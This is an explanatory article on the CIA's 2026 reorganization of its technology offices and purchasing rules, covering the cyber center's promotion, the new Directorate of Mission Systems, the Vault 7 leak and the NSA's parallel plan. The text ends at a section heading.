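# The CIA's 2026 technology reorganization and its six-month purchasing goal

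## What the CIA announced and when the changes were made

The CIA's 2026 technology reorganization is a set of changes to how the US Central Intelligence Agency divides technology work among its offices and buys technology from private companies. John Ratcliffe, the agency's director, described the changes in a speech on June 30, 2026, at a Washington conference held by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. He also said the agency aimed to complete most technology purchases within six months. The changes were all under way before he spoke. His prepared text has a good deal about artificial intelligence and almost nothing about quantum computing, although several news outlets summed up the speech over the next few days as a reorganization around both.

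### How the CIA is organized

The CIA collects and analyzes foreign intelligence for the president and other senior policymakers. It also carries out covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's role. According to the CIA's web page *Organization*, the president nominates the director, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the director manages the agency's operations, staff and budget. Ratcliffe took office as director on January 23, 2025. He had earlier been Director of National Intelligence, the official to whom the CIA director reports, according to his official CIA biography.

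The agency has five permanent branches, called directorates. A CIA leaflet from before the changes describes them roughly as follows:

- The Directorate of Operations recruits and runs human sources abroad and carries out covert action.
- The Directorate of Analysis turns intelligence from every kind of source into assessments for the president, policymakers and the military.
- The Directorate of Science and Technology builds and uses technical tools for collecting intelligence and protecting operations.
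- The Directorate of Support supplies the other branches with whatever else they need to work.
- The Directorate of Digital Innovation ran the agency's computing infrastructure and its digital and cyber work.

The reorganization changed one directorate, the Directorate of Digital Innovation. It opened on October 1, 2015, and the CIA (2015) announced it as the first new directorate since 1963. The CIA's *Directorate of Digital Innovation* lists the directorate's responsibilities as office computing, data, AI, cyber defense, cyber collection (getting intelligence out of foreign computer systems) and open-source intelligence (intelligence from material that anyone can obtain, such as foreign broadcasts).

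A directorate hires officers, trains them and manages their careers, but many of them do their daily work in a mission center, which brings together officers from several directorates to work on one region or problem. An analyst of Chinese missiles, for example, might belong to the Directorate of Analysis for her whole career and spend years of it in the China Mission Center. The CIA's *Ask Molly* (2024), a question-and-answer column for the public, compares the directorates to the branches of the US military and the mission centers to its combatant commands, which direct forces from all the branches in a given part of the world.

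That column, from December 2024, lists eleven mission centers. The website also listed eleven in late November 2026, but not the same ones. The newer list adds the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA's unit for cyber espionage and offensive cyber operations, and omits the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, the only center on the earlier list with "technology" in its name. It also has an Americas and Counternarcotics Mission Center in place of the Western Hemisphere Mission Center.

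### What Ratcliffe said on June 30

Parts of the speech depend on terms that government buyers use in a particular sense. Acquisition is the whole process from stating a need to having a usable product. Procurement is the part that ends in a signed contract. After the contract is signed, a system still needs an authority to operate before anyone can use it. This is an official's written acceptance of the security risk of running the system on a government network. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time.

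In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) described new purchasing rules, called the Acquisition Framework, that move decisions to the officials closest to the need. He credited the rules with nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. He conceded that the CIA had been a difficult customer, partly because of its security requirements and partly because it had poorly coordinated its approaches to companies. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships is meant to give companies a single point of contact.

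The CIA also reorganized the offices that run its internal technology. The Directorate of Digital Innovation has become the Directorate of Mission Systems, which keeps cybersecurity, data and infrastructure but gives up offensive cyber operations and open-source work. As part of this change, the agency has begun what Ratcliffe called a "data sprint", a project to put its data into common forms, connect separate collections and train officers to use the results. He also said he had raised the Center for Cyber Intelligence to a mission center, and called it the sword to the new directorate's shield.

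Ratcliffe told the audience that the changes were more than "redrawn lines on an org chart". His text gives outsiders little to test that claim with, because it has no budgets or staff numbers and does not name the head of any new or altered office. He also credited progress to "our new Acquisition Framework and Procurement Executive". The person in that job is new, but the job already appears on an organization chart that the CIA (2015) released in October 2015.

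Ratcliffe was speaking to companies that sell to the government, as a guest of AWS, which has long sold cloud services to the CIA. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that at the same summit AWS offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, through October 2030, for moving work onto its cloud, and that Amazon expected the CIA to use the offer. The speech was partly an invitation to do business, which is a reason to read its account of faster purchasing with some care.

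### When the changes took effect

The CIA made the first change in October 2025, when it promoted the Center for Cyber Intelligence without a public announcement. The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division* reported the move the following year and suggested that the long government shutdown in autumn 2025 might explain the silence. The agency had told Congress, and a CIA spokeswoman, Liz Lyons, confirmed the move to the reporter. The center had been part of the Directorate of Digital Innovation since 2015, and its head now reports directly to Ratcliffe. In the same reorganization, the CIA closed the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which the Biden administration had set up partly to look for technologies useful in gathering intelligence, and moved its work to other offices.

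The purchasing changes followed. Efstathia Fragogiannis, who had worked at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, became the CIA's procurement chief in November 2025 (Defense One, 2026). In a short press release on February 9, 2026, the CIA (2026) announced the Acquisition Framework and promised to cut the time between defining a requirement and receiving authority to operate.

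| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2015 | The Directorate of Digital Innovation begins work |
| January 23, 2025 | Ratcliffe becomes director of the CIA |
| October 2025 | Ratcliffe makes the Center for Cyber Intelligence a mission center |
| November 2025 | Fragogiannis joins as procurement chief |
| February 9, 2026 | The CIA announces the Acquisition Framework |
| Unknown, no later than June 30, 2026 | The Directorate of Mission Systems replaces the Directorate of Digital Innovation; the Office of Corporate Partnerships opens |
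| June 30, 2026 | Ratcliffe speaks at the AWS summit |
| July 16, 2026 | The CIA posts the prepared text of the speech |

The posted text and most of the coverage date from July 2026, but none of the changes in the table were made that month.

The start date of the Directorate of Mission Systems is the least certain. In his prepared text, Ratcliffe says only that the agency had "recently undertaken" the change. *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach*, The Record's report on the speech, says he noted that "last year" he had promoted the cyber center and transformed the digital directorate. If "last year" applies to both changes, the new directorate dates from 2025, but it may apply only to the cyber center's promotion. Ratcliffe's official biography credits him with establishing the directorate but gives no date.

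The CIA's website does not show when the changes were made. In late July 2026, the newest press release listed on its *News and Stories* page was from February 20, and the list had nothing on the new directorate, the cyber center's promotion or the speech. The old directorate's page was still online in mid-August and described it in the present tense. The site clearly lags behind events, so an old page there is poor evidence that an old office still exists.

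The new directorate probably took its present form no earlier than October 2025, because it has no offensive cyber duties and the unit that carried out offensive cyber operations left its predecessor that month. It existed by June 30, 2026. The Record's earlier article, on the cyber center's promotion, mentions the Directorate of Digital Innovation but no successor. That may mean that the change had not yet happened in the first months of 2026, or only that the reporter had not heard of it. The Office of Corporate Partnerships is even harder to date, because Ratcliffe said that the agency had established it but did not say when.

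Several reports were unclear about this sequence. FedScoop described the cyber center's promotion and the directorate's change as parts of one restructuring, without mentioning that the promotion was eight months old. Insurance Journal (2026) wrote that Ratcliffe "promised to make organizational changes", as though the changes were still to come.

### AI and quantum computing in the headlines

The idea that the CIA reorganized for the sake of AI and quantum computing dates from the day of the speech. FedScoop opened its story by saying the agency was reorganizing its acquisition and technology directorates "to better embrace" emerging technologies such as these two. A day later, *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing*, an SC Media brief citing FedScoop, stated the purpose more strongly, saying the agency had reorganized "to prioritize" them. Insurance Journal reported that Ratcliffe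 vowed to step up the agency's efforts to deploy both.

Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical time. Ratcliffe uses the word "quantum" once in his prepared text, in a sentence about how advances in "AI, quantum, and biotech" are changing economies and war. He then gives the example of robots and drones that run on AI. He announces no quantum program, purchase or office. Biotechnology did not make the headlines, although he gives it the same weight in that sentence.

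He may have said more about quantum computing on stage. Reporters worked from the speech as he gave it, more than two weeks before the CIA posted the text, and the two versions differ in places. FedScoop quotes him on "the reality of conflict and asymmetric warfare", but the text omits the last three words. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes him as saying that the agency had "stripped away" its red tape, while the text says that it is still doing so. But none of the reports quotes a spoken sentence about quantum computing, and The Record, MeriTalk and *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* (Bennet, 2026) don't mention the subject at all. Most likely, FedScoop took a word from a list in the speech and made it one of two examples in its first sentence, and SC Media then made it half of its headline.

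The phrase about embracing AI and quantum computing began as a reporter's summary, but in September 2026 CyberScoop's *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* repeated it almost word for word as something Director Ratcliffe had said. CyberScoop and FedScoop belong to the same publisher. Readers of the CyberScoop article would have no reason to doubt the attribution.

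The headlines about AI are closer to the text of the speech. Ratcliffe gives the subject six paragraphs near the end. He says that the CIA "must excel" in AI, that its widespread adoption of AI is changing how it works, and that in conversations with the president's security and economic advisers, the capabilities of frontier models had seemed comparable to "digital nuclear weapons". Insurance Journal joined that phrase to "rewriting the reality of conflict", which comes much earlier in the prepared text and also refers to quantum technology and biotechnology. Ratcliffe also argues that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free way to adopt new technology.

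Even so, the passage is more about urgency and attitude than organization. Ratcliffe announces no AI directorate or mission center, and he names no model that officers use and no contract to buy one. AI was already among the duties of the old Directorate of Digital Innovation, and when he lists the core functions of its successor, he mentions cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. He justifies the new directorate by saying it will strengthen the foundation of the agency's information technology. The reorganization can fairly be said to serve AI, since a model is of little use to an officer if the data is scattered or the network cannot run it, and the new purchasing rules should bring in AI products along with everything else. But it serves every other kind of software in the same way. "A reorganization of technology offices and purchasing, partly in order to adopt AI faster" would be a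 more accurate headline than the ones that ran.

### Where the information comes from

Nearly all of this account relies on the CIA's own statements. When the Acquisition Framework launched, the public record consisted of the February 9 press release and an unnamed CIA official's conversation with the news site Nextgov/FCW, which Defense One's report draws on. The information on the Directorate of Mission Systems and the Office of Corporate Partnerships comes from Ratcliffe's speech and a few later remarks by his deputy, Michael Ellis.

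The cyber center's promotion is better documented. A reporter published it before Ratcliffe mentioned it in the speech, the spokeswoman confirmed it, and the agency's list of mission centers now includes the center. The Record also spoke to former officials who thought the promotion was important, including one who called it "a big deal" that would bring the center more money and influence. They spoke anonymously, however, and as former officials they may have been describing how such promotions usually work rather than what happened in this one.

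Ellis gave the fullest later account on September 8, 2026, at a cybersecurity conference in Washington. According to The Record's *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro* (2026), he said that mission-center status "smooths out reporting chains" and helps the agency direct resources to cyber work. As evidence, he cited the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, three months after the promotion, and said it had depended on intelligence from the center's cyber operations. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how those operations had located Maduro. The published accounts of his remarks also do not show that the center had to leave the digital directorate to do this work.

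## Dividing the technology work among offices

The cyber center's move out of the Directorate of Digital Innovation is the best documented of several transfers. The CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024) describes in detail how the old directorate organized its work. Ratcliffe described the new arrangement in only a few sentences, which do not cover all of the old directorate's work.

### Who does each job

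| Work | Before October 2025 | By June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations and cyber espionage | Center for Cyber Intelligence, inside the Directorate of Digital Innovation | Center for Cyber Intelligence, now a mission center whose head reports to the director |
| Defensive cybersecurity | Office of Cyber Security, inside the Directorate of Digital Innovation | Directorate of Mission Systems |
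| Data and computing infrastructure | Agency Data Office and Information Technology Enterprise, both inside the Directorate of Digital Innovation | Directorate of Mission Systems |
| Open-source collection | Open Source Enterprise, inside the Directorate of Digital Innovation | Outside the Directorate of Mission Systems; the CIA has not said where |
| Scouting for new technology | Digital Futures, inside the Directorate of Digital Innovation, and the Transnational and Technology Mission Center | Unnamed offices took over the mission center's work; the place of Digital Futures is unknown |
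| Spy equipment | Directorate of Science and Technology | Probably the same; Ratcliffe did not discuss it |

Cybersecurity, data and infrastructure changed least. The old directorate brought together the agency's chief information officer, chief data officer and chief information security officer in what the CIA called a "Digital C-Suite", so they could influence computing work across the agency. The duties Ratcliffe listed for the Directorate of Mission Systems cover all three jobs, although he did not mention the officers who hold them.

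It is less clear which office now searches for new technology. The Record reported that the Transnational and Technology Mission Center's share of the search went to "other offices performing similar work". Digital Futures, which worked with companies and universities to find products that could meet the agency's needs, is an obvious candidate if it still exists. The new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact, but the CIA still needs people to look for products that no company has thought to offer it.

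Ratcliffe promised a "fundamental reshaping of CIA's approach to technology" in his speech but did not mention the Directorate of Science and Technology. The simplest explanation is that its work stayed the same. Still, the boundary between spy equipment and computer hacking has moved before. The Center for Cyber Intelligence grew out of units that the Directorate of Science and Technology and the Directorate of Operations set up in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers were becoming common. Ratcliffe did not say whether the center's promotion moved that boundary again.

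### Where the open-source work went

Nobody has publicly identified which office now handles the CIA's open-source work. Ratcliffe said only that the Directorate of Mission Systems does not have it. FedScoop reported that the cyber center had taken on the old directorate's offensive duties, but did not say which office had taken on its open-source duties.

The office that does this work is older than the CIA. It began in February 1941 as the Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service, which listened to foreign radio, including Nazi broadcasts. By 2024 its officers mostly monitored foreign social and digital media, using AI to help sort the material. They also led the discipline for all US intelligence agencies, a role called "functional manager". *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*, a commentary in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, also describes the office as part of the digital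 directorate and the current holder of that role. A change in the office's position could therefore affect people outside the CIA.

The CIA's open-source office has also been moved before. *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, describes two of the changes. In 2005 the Open Source Center, under the Director of National Intelligence, replaced the old broadcast service. In October 2015 the CIA renamed it the Open Source Enterprise and put it in the new digital directorate. *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the office has moved repeatedly and that the intelligence agencies have not settled which office should handle open-source work.

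It may now belong to another CIA directorate or have become an office of its own. A return to the Director of National Intelligence looks less likely, since Congress has been considering cuts to that office. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would abolish several of the office's positions and units, including its chief data officer and an innovation unit. But these proposed cuts are only weak evidence about a decision the CIA had already made.

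Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, reported that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had discovered a November 2026 breach of a system for analyzing open-source intelligence. An unnamed source told him that the intruders had not reached classified information or networks. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that an adversary could still learn a good deal by seeing what analysts search for, and that these systems are hard to protect because they have to stay connected to the public internet.

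The breach shows why the division of duties matters for the CIA's open-source work. The Directorate of Mission Systems is responsible for cybersecurity and another office is responsible for the collection, though the breach does not reveal which one. The two offices have to agree on how much risk to accept on a system that cannot be cut off from the internet.

Congress may get a clearer picture of agencies' open-source work than the public does. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would require the Director of National Intelligence to report how much each agency spends on open-source work and how many people it assigns to it. The House included major open-source reforms in its bill the year before, but the final law did not include them.

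### Three designs in ten years

Three CIA directors have rearranged the agency's technology work since 2015, each for a different reason.

John Brennan announced the first of these designs in March 2015. Nine officers had spent three months studying the agency's management, according to PBS's *CIA chief announces sweeping agency overhaul*, and Brennan complained that there was often no single person he could hold accountable for spying in a given part of the world. To solve this, he created ten mission centers, six for regions and four for subjects such as counterterrorism. The Washington Post, quoted in Roll Call's *CIA undergoes major reorganization* (2015), described them as largely modeled on the agency's existing counterterrorism center. That center had joined thousands of analysts and spies in one organization, The Intercept (2015) reported, and also directed the agency's drone strikes.

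Brennan created a directorate for digital work instead. The CIA said at the time that the directorate would spread digital and cyber skills across the agency and manage the careers of the people who had them. It also combined offensive and defensive cyber work, which the CIA later said was for "better integration, coordination, and transparency". There is a practical case for combining them, since those who break into foreign networks know what an intruder looks for and network defenders see what foreign intruders are doing.

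The drawback was that one official had to oversee a very wide range of work, from office computers to espionage, and the head of the cyber center had to go through that official to reach the director. Brennan did not include the cyber center among his ten mission centers, even though it had its own mission and needed analysts and operators as much as the regional centers did. In that respect, Ratcliffe extended Brennan's idea when he promoted the center.

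In October 2021, William Burns added a chief technology officer, the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, and a separate mission center for China. He was responding to reviews he had ordered of the agency's approach to China, technology, people and partnerships. The CIA (2021) said the technology center would deal with global issues important to American competitiveness, including new technologies, economic security, climate change and global health. The agency also announced a fellowship to bring in outside experts for a year or two.

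His design made technology one of the agency's main intelligence subjects, whereas Brennan had treated it mainly as a skill that every office needed. But the new center had to divide its attention among subjects that would have included semiconductors and pandemics. It also added another office to those already looking for new technology. The center lasted four years. The Record reported that its work went to offices doing "similar work," which suggests that the CIA had come to see some of it as duplication.

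Ratcliffe said the agency had "streamlined" the Directorate of Mission Systems so that it could concentrate on core functions and strengthen the agency's information technology. In September 2026 CyberScoop quoted his deputy, Michael Ellis, as saying that the new directorate's purpose was "to deliver tech to our workforce to enable mission rapidly and efficiently." Liz Lyons, the CIA spokeswoman, told The Record that the cyber center's promotion would improve the agency's methods and its intelligence on foreign cyber threats, and would help ensure that no target was out of reach.

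These are sensible aims, but the agency has not explained why the benefits of combining offense and defense no longer outweigh the drawbacks. It was still promoting those benefits in October 2024. The two sides now have separate chiefs. If they disagree about, for example, whether to share a discovery that would help protect the CIA's own computers, the director's office may have to settle the dispute.

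Mission centers borrow their officers from the directorates, and the old digital directorate hired and trained the cyber specialists. Its successor has no offensive cyber duties, and Ratcliffe did not say whether it still recruits and trains the people who carry out offensive operations. The cyber center may do this itself, or another directorate may have taken over. Either arrangement could work, but the CIA competes with private companies for these specialists, so one office needs to be clearly responsible for recruiting them.

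### What the cyber center gained

The promotion gave the center a direct line to the director and priority for money and staff. Neither the CIA nor The Record published figures, so the size of the gain is unknown. The center already had substantial resources. A former CIA official described it to The Record as a "huge outfit with a huge budget", responsible for analysis and operations as well as the technology used in them.

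Another former intelligence official told The Record that directors promote an office either because its importance is obvious or because they want to make it a strategic priority. Ratcliffe had already done this for drug trafficking, with a new center to support the administration's campaign against the cartels. At his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2025, he said he wanted the CIA to develop tools for going "on offense" against adversaries in cyberspace and let others decide whether to use them. He argued that foreign governments would be deterred only if their attacks on the United States had consequences.

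The former CIA official doubted that the agency was the right organization for more aggressive cyber operations, and asked what would happen if US Cyber Command, the military's command for cyber operations, also wanted to be more aggressive. The official told The Record that using cyber operations to deter other countries would be the Pentagon's job, not the CIA's.

This is a serious objection because deterrence can conflict with espionage. A threat deters a foreign government only if that government knows about it, but a spy with access to a foreign network usually wants to keep that access secret for as long as possible. A Cyber Command attack on the same network could expose the CIA's access, and the agency would lose the intelligence. Ratcliffe nevertheless said in his June speech that the center and the new directorate would "deter, degrade, and disrupt" attacks on American infrastructure,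 without explaining how the CIA would divide that job with the military.

The overlap extends to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. A provision in the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would have the NSA's director guide and coordinate signals intelligence (intelligence from communications and other electronic signals) across all the intelligence agencies. The committee does not say in its summary how much of the CIA's cyber espionage the provision would cover. If it covered much of that work, the NSA's director would gain a say in what the center does shortly after the center gained direct access to the CIA's director.

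### Vault 7 and the security of the CIA's own systems

The strongest evidence on how the CIA balances building tools against protecting them comes from a failure in its cyber center. On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, announced that it had obtained hacking tools from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, a collection it called "Vault 7". The CIA set up a task force, which reported its findings in the *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017).

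The public can read only part of the report. According to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, the senator obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department after it was used as evidence in a court case about the stolen tools. Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, then wrote to John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence at the time, to ask what he was doing about such weaknesses.

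The task force called the leak the largest data loss in the CIA's history. It concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of material in the spring of 2016. It could not be more exact because the center's development network did not monitor its users. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force wrote that the agency might still not have known if the thief had given the material to a foreign government that kept quiet. A court later sentenced Joshua Schulte over the leak. He was an agency software engineer who prosecutors said had worked in the center.

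According to the CIA report, the center had concentrated on "building cyber weapons at the expense of securing their own systems", and its daily security had become "woefully lax". For instance, users shared administrators' passwords, and the center had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another. It also had not prepared for the possibility that the tools would become public. The task force blamed a culture that had developed over years and too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security.

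The task force did not blame the center alone. Most of the center's managers in 2017 had arrived after the theft, and its network had met all the agency's requirements at the time, which were too weak. For years, operational units had built and run their own computer systems outside the control of the central technology office, a practice the task force called "shadow IT". They wanted systems that suited their work and did not want to wait. No single officer had the power to ensure that all the agency's systems were secure from beginning to end, so nobody was accountable when a system was insecure.

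The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. The center had guarded that folder more closely, and the folder's size would have made it harder to copy.

The theft took place roughly six months after Brennan put offense and defense in the same directorate. That is too soon to blame his design for a culture that had taken years to form, or to expect it to have fixed that culture. But putting hackers and defenders under one chief was not enough to protect the hackers' network.

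Ratcliffe's separation of the two could improve security. The head of the Directorate of Mission Systems does not have to produce hacking tools, and so has less reason to relax security to finish them sooner. But the cyber center now has more influence in the agency and direct access to the director, so its managers are in a better position to ask for an exception if they find a security rule inconvenient.

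It matters a great deal whether the new directorate can enforce its rules on the center's networks and monitor activity on them. Its name is encouraging, because in the 2017 report a "mission system" is a computer system that an operational unit manages for itself, the kind that the central technology office had failed to control. A Directorate of Mission Systems with authority over all such systems would achieve much of what the task force wanted. However, Ratcliffe did not say that it has this authority, and the name may only mean that the directorate supplies systems for the agency's missions.

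Ratcliffe also said in his June speech that the agency would "take smart risks". Nine years earlier, the task force had written that the CIA had to distinguish smart risks from shortcuts and waivers that endangered its work. Ratcliffe spoke much more about the danger of moving too slowly than about the danger of such shortcuts.

### The Venezuela operation as evidence

The agency justifies the cyber center's promotion mainly by citing the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, in Operation Absolute Resolve. Ellis credited the center with the "flawless intelligence picture" that let American forces find and seize him within four minutes of landing.

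Ellis's claim about the center's role may well be true. Inventing it would have been risky because members of Congress could ask about it. He gave no details, though the CIA has good reasons to keep its methods secret, and the outside evidence is thin. President Donald Trump and others attributed power outages during the operation to a cyberattack. CyberScoop reported that experts thought cyber operations might have contributed, but that the visible physical attacks alone could plausibly explain the outages.

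The dispute over the power supply does not contradict Ellis, who was talking about how the agency located Maduro. But it means the outage, which would have been the most visible sign of a successful cyber operation, is not clear evidence of one. Even if hackers did cut the power, they could have been from Cyber Command rather than the CIA.

If the center did everything Ellis credited it with, that would show that cyber espionage is valuable, which few people doubt. To justify the promotion, he would also have to show that the center could not have done the same work inside the digital directorate. It became a mission center only about three months before the operation, after ten years of work with a large budget. Gaining access to a well-guarded leader's communications or surroundings can take a long time, so at least some of the groundwork probably predates the promotion.

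Ratcliffe said in his speech that the CIA had provided a "flawless intelligence picture" for the American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, when the cyber center was still part of the digital directorate. He did not say how much of that intelligence came from hacking. If the agency's intelligence was already flawless before the reorganization, another flawless operation afterward is weak evidence of an improvement.

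The promotion may still have helped. A center with priority for staff could have moved people onto Venezuela quickly, and its head could have settled problems directly with Ratcliffe. Ellis made a similar argument when he said the new status had helped the agency "better align resources" around cyber work. A comparison of how long the same request from the center took before and after the promotion would have been more persuasive than the capture.

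### The National Security Agency's plan

In September 2026, news reports described a similar reorganization at the NSA. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency planned to create five mission centers and expected to start in October. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026), drawing on a Washington Post report, lists their subjects as AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. A "mission director" would lead each center.

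The CIA and the NSA are both using mission centers to give certain subjects more weight, but they have chosen different subjects. The NSA would give AI its own center. The CIA has closed its technology mission center and expects its other offices to adopt AI as part of their work. A separate AI center can gather scarce experts in one place, but other offices may then leave the subject to them. If every office is responsible for AI, some may do little about it.

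The agencies also differ on cybersecurity. The NSA's plan would give it a mission center, while the CIA has promoted its offensive unit and left defense in a directorate that serves the rest of the agency. The comparison is only rough, because the NSA protects networks throughout the government and the CIA's defenders mainly protect the CIA's own networks. Still, the CIA's choice gives the people who break into foreign networks a special claim on money and staff, and nothing public indicates that its network defenders have one.

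Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, called the NSA's plan "probably necessary". He said that in 2018 intruders typically needed hours to spread from the first computer they entered to others on the same network, and that by 2025 the average was 29 minutes. But he did not think a new structure would be enough by itself, saying, "I think it's how you implement the change." Nakasone left the NSA before it drew up this plan, and he sits on the board of OpenAI, which has an interest in how the government adopts AI.

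His main practical worry was staffing. He said that the average age in the government's national security workforce was 47, that only 10% were under 30 and that 13.5% could retire immediately. A staff shortage limits what any reorganization can do. When the CIA gives its cyber center priority in staffing, the center competes for specialists with the Directorate of Mission Systems, which needs many of the same skills.

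### Judging whether a reorganization worked

The CIA has reorganized often enough that it should have learned something about whether reorganizing helps, but it has published very little that would let anyone else find out. The task force's report, written to investigate a theft, is probably the most revealing public document about the early months of Brennan's design. The brief account of the Transnational and Technology Mission Center's closure omits what the center had achieved and where it had fallen short.

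In Ratcliffe's official biography, the CIA credits him with a 25% increase in foreign intelligence collection. The agency does not say there what it counted, over what period, or how much of the increase came after October 2025. More reports may also mean more reports of little value. Ratcliffe changed several other things at about the same time, including the agency's priorities and its willingness to take risks, so even a precise figure would not isolate the effect of moving one office.

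A fair test would compare the same work before and after the change. For the cyber center, the measure could be how long it takes to get people and equipment for an urgent operation. For the Directorate of Mission Systems, it could be the share of the agency's computer systems, including the cyber center's, on which security officers can see what users are doing. The CIA could give both figures to the congressional intelligence committees without making them public. It would also need to keep the new structure in place long enough to collect them. Brennan warned in 2015 that changes like his would take time, and Burns added to Brennan's design six years later.

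## Choosing a supplier and signing the contract

The CIA has not published its Acquisition Framework. In a February 2026 press release, the agency summarized it in two sentences, which mention central vetting of suppliers, a shorter security authorization for software and "clear pathways" for buying prototypes. Ratcliffe added in June that lower-ranking officials now make more of the decisions. But the law governing the agency's purchasing is public, and CIA officials have described parts of the process at industry events, so an outsider can follow most of a purchase from a stated need to a signed contract.

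### Stating the need

A purchase begins when an office, such as a mission center, decides it needs something. A contracting officer then helps the office work out how to buy it. Margaret Augustine, then the CIA's procurement executive, said in a talk that contracting officers were responsible for a purchase "from cradle to grave" and acted as business advisers to the offices they served. Her talk is reported in *Innovative Changes Enhancing CIA Acquisition* (2021) by INSA, an association of intelligence agencies and their contractors.

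Government buyers have traditionally written a detailed specification and then asked companies to meet it. This works better for satellites than for software, which may change several times before the specification is finished. FedScoop's *The CIA wants to turbocharge commercial tech buying* reports that the Framework gives priority to commercial products. An office that buys this way describes its problem, looks at what companies already sell and adjusts its requirements to fit.

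The CIA's procurement chief, Efstathia Fragogiannis, discussed this approach on a panel covered in GovCIO Media's *IC Agencies ‘Operate in the Gray’ to Accelerate Acquisition*. Another panelist, Tammy Griffith of the NSA, advised buyers to get the principles right, sign, and change the contract later if necessary. This saves months of drafting, but the final product may then differ a good deal from the one companies competed to supply.

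Fragogiannis said that the CIA had sped up its purchases partly by cutting the number of acquisition reviews. She wants staff to be "more comfortable operating in the gray" and to rely less on processes that "overbuild compliance". The article does not identify which reviews the agency cut. Dropping reviews that repeated earlier ones would do no harm, but a review by a lawyer or a security specialist may be the only chance to catch a problem.

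### Finding companies

Companies could approach the CIA in several ways before the reorganization. Juliane Gallina, then head of the Directorate of Digital Innovation, described some of them in GovCon Wire's *CIA’s DDI Pursuing Better Relationship With GovCons* (2025). She said her Digital Futures team had introduced more than 350 new vendors in 2024, though an introduction did not mean an immediate contract. The directorate also held a pitch day for AI products, for which 103 companies submitted 203 ideas and 46 companies were chosen to present.

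The CIA's procurement office held its own industry days and ran an online portal. Augustine had also placed acquisition officers in the Transnational and Technology Mission Center to help reach new businesses. A company could easily end up talking to several parts of the agency that did not know about one another.

The Office of Corporate Partnerships is supposed to fix this by giving companies a "single point of access". Ratcliffe said little else about it and did not explain whether the office can start a purchase or only pass companies on to the people who can. If it can only make introductions, companies will face less confusion but will still have to find an office with a need and a budget.

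FedScoop reported that the new office had already begun dealing with SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell. In the prepared text, however, Ratcliffe says that he himself invited the leaders of these companies to the CIA early in his tenure, and he does not connect the visits to the office. All four companies are large. The problem he described, of poorly coordinated approaches to individual companies, also mainly affects large companies, since a start-up is unlikely to hear from even one part of the CIA.

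The CIA's web page for potential partners does not mention the new office. The page may be out of date, like others on the site. It directs companies to a contact form or to the vendor portal, which the CIA describes as "industry's access point". The agency promises to reply to the form within 45 days only if it is interested, so a start-up has to wait that long before it can treat silence as a no.

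In 2022, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to plan for a similar office, called an "Office of Commercial Integration," in each appropriate intelligence agency and to study whether the plan was advisable. The law, reproduced on the legal reference site CounselStack, did not require anyone to open such an office, but the plan had to cover staff with expertise in contracting, authorizations to operate, and security clearances for people and buildings. Newcomers are most likely to get stuck on these matters, and Ratcliffe did not say whether his office has people who can help with them.

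### In-Q-Tel, the older route to start-ups

The CIA has had a separate way of reaching start-ups since 1999, when it launched In-Q-Tel. Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026) describes In-Q-Tel as a nonprofit investment arm that finds and funds young companies whose products could help intelligence and defense agencies. In-Q-Tel invests in companies, while the CIA's contracting officers buy from them. One of its best-known early investments was in Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth after Google bought the company.

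A start-up may have only enough money for another year, and a government purchase can take longer than that. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community’s Acquisition Revolution*, an opinion article, says that many start-ups with useful products walked away because they found the contracting process so slow and opaque. An investment from In-Q-Tel can keep a start-up going in the meantime and give it a reason to adapt its product for government use. The agency still has to buy the product afterward, so In-Q-Tel could never fully make up for slow contracting.

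If the Framework works, start-ups will need less help to survive the wait. In-Q-Tel would still be useful for technologies that are years from being products, because contracting officers have nothing to buy yet. Neither the press release nor Ratcliffe's speech mentions In-Q-Tel, so its place in the new arrangement is unclear.

### Vetting the supplier

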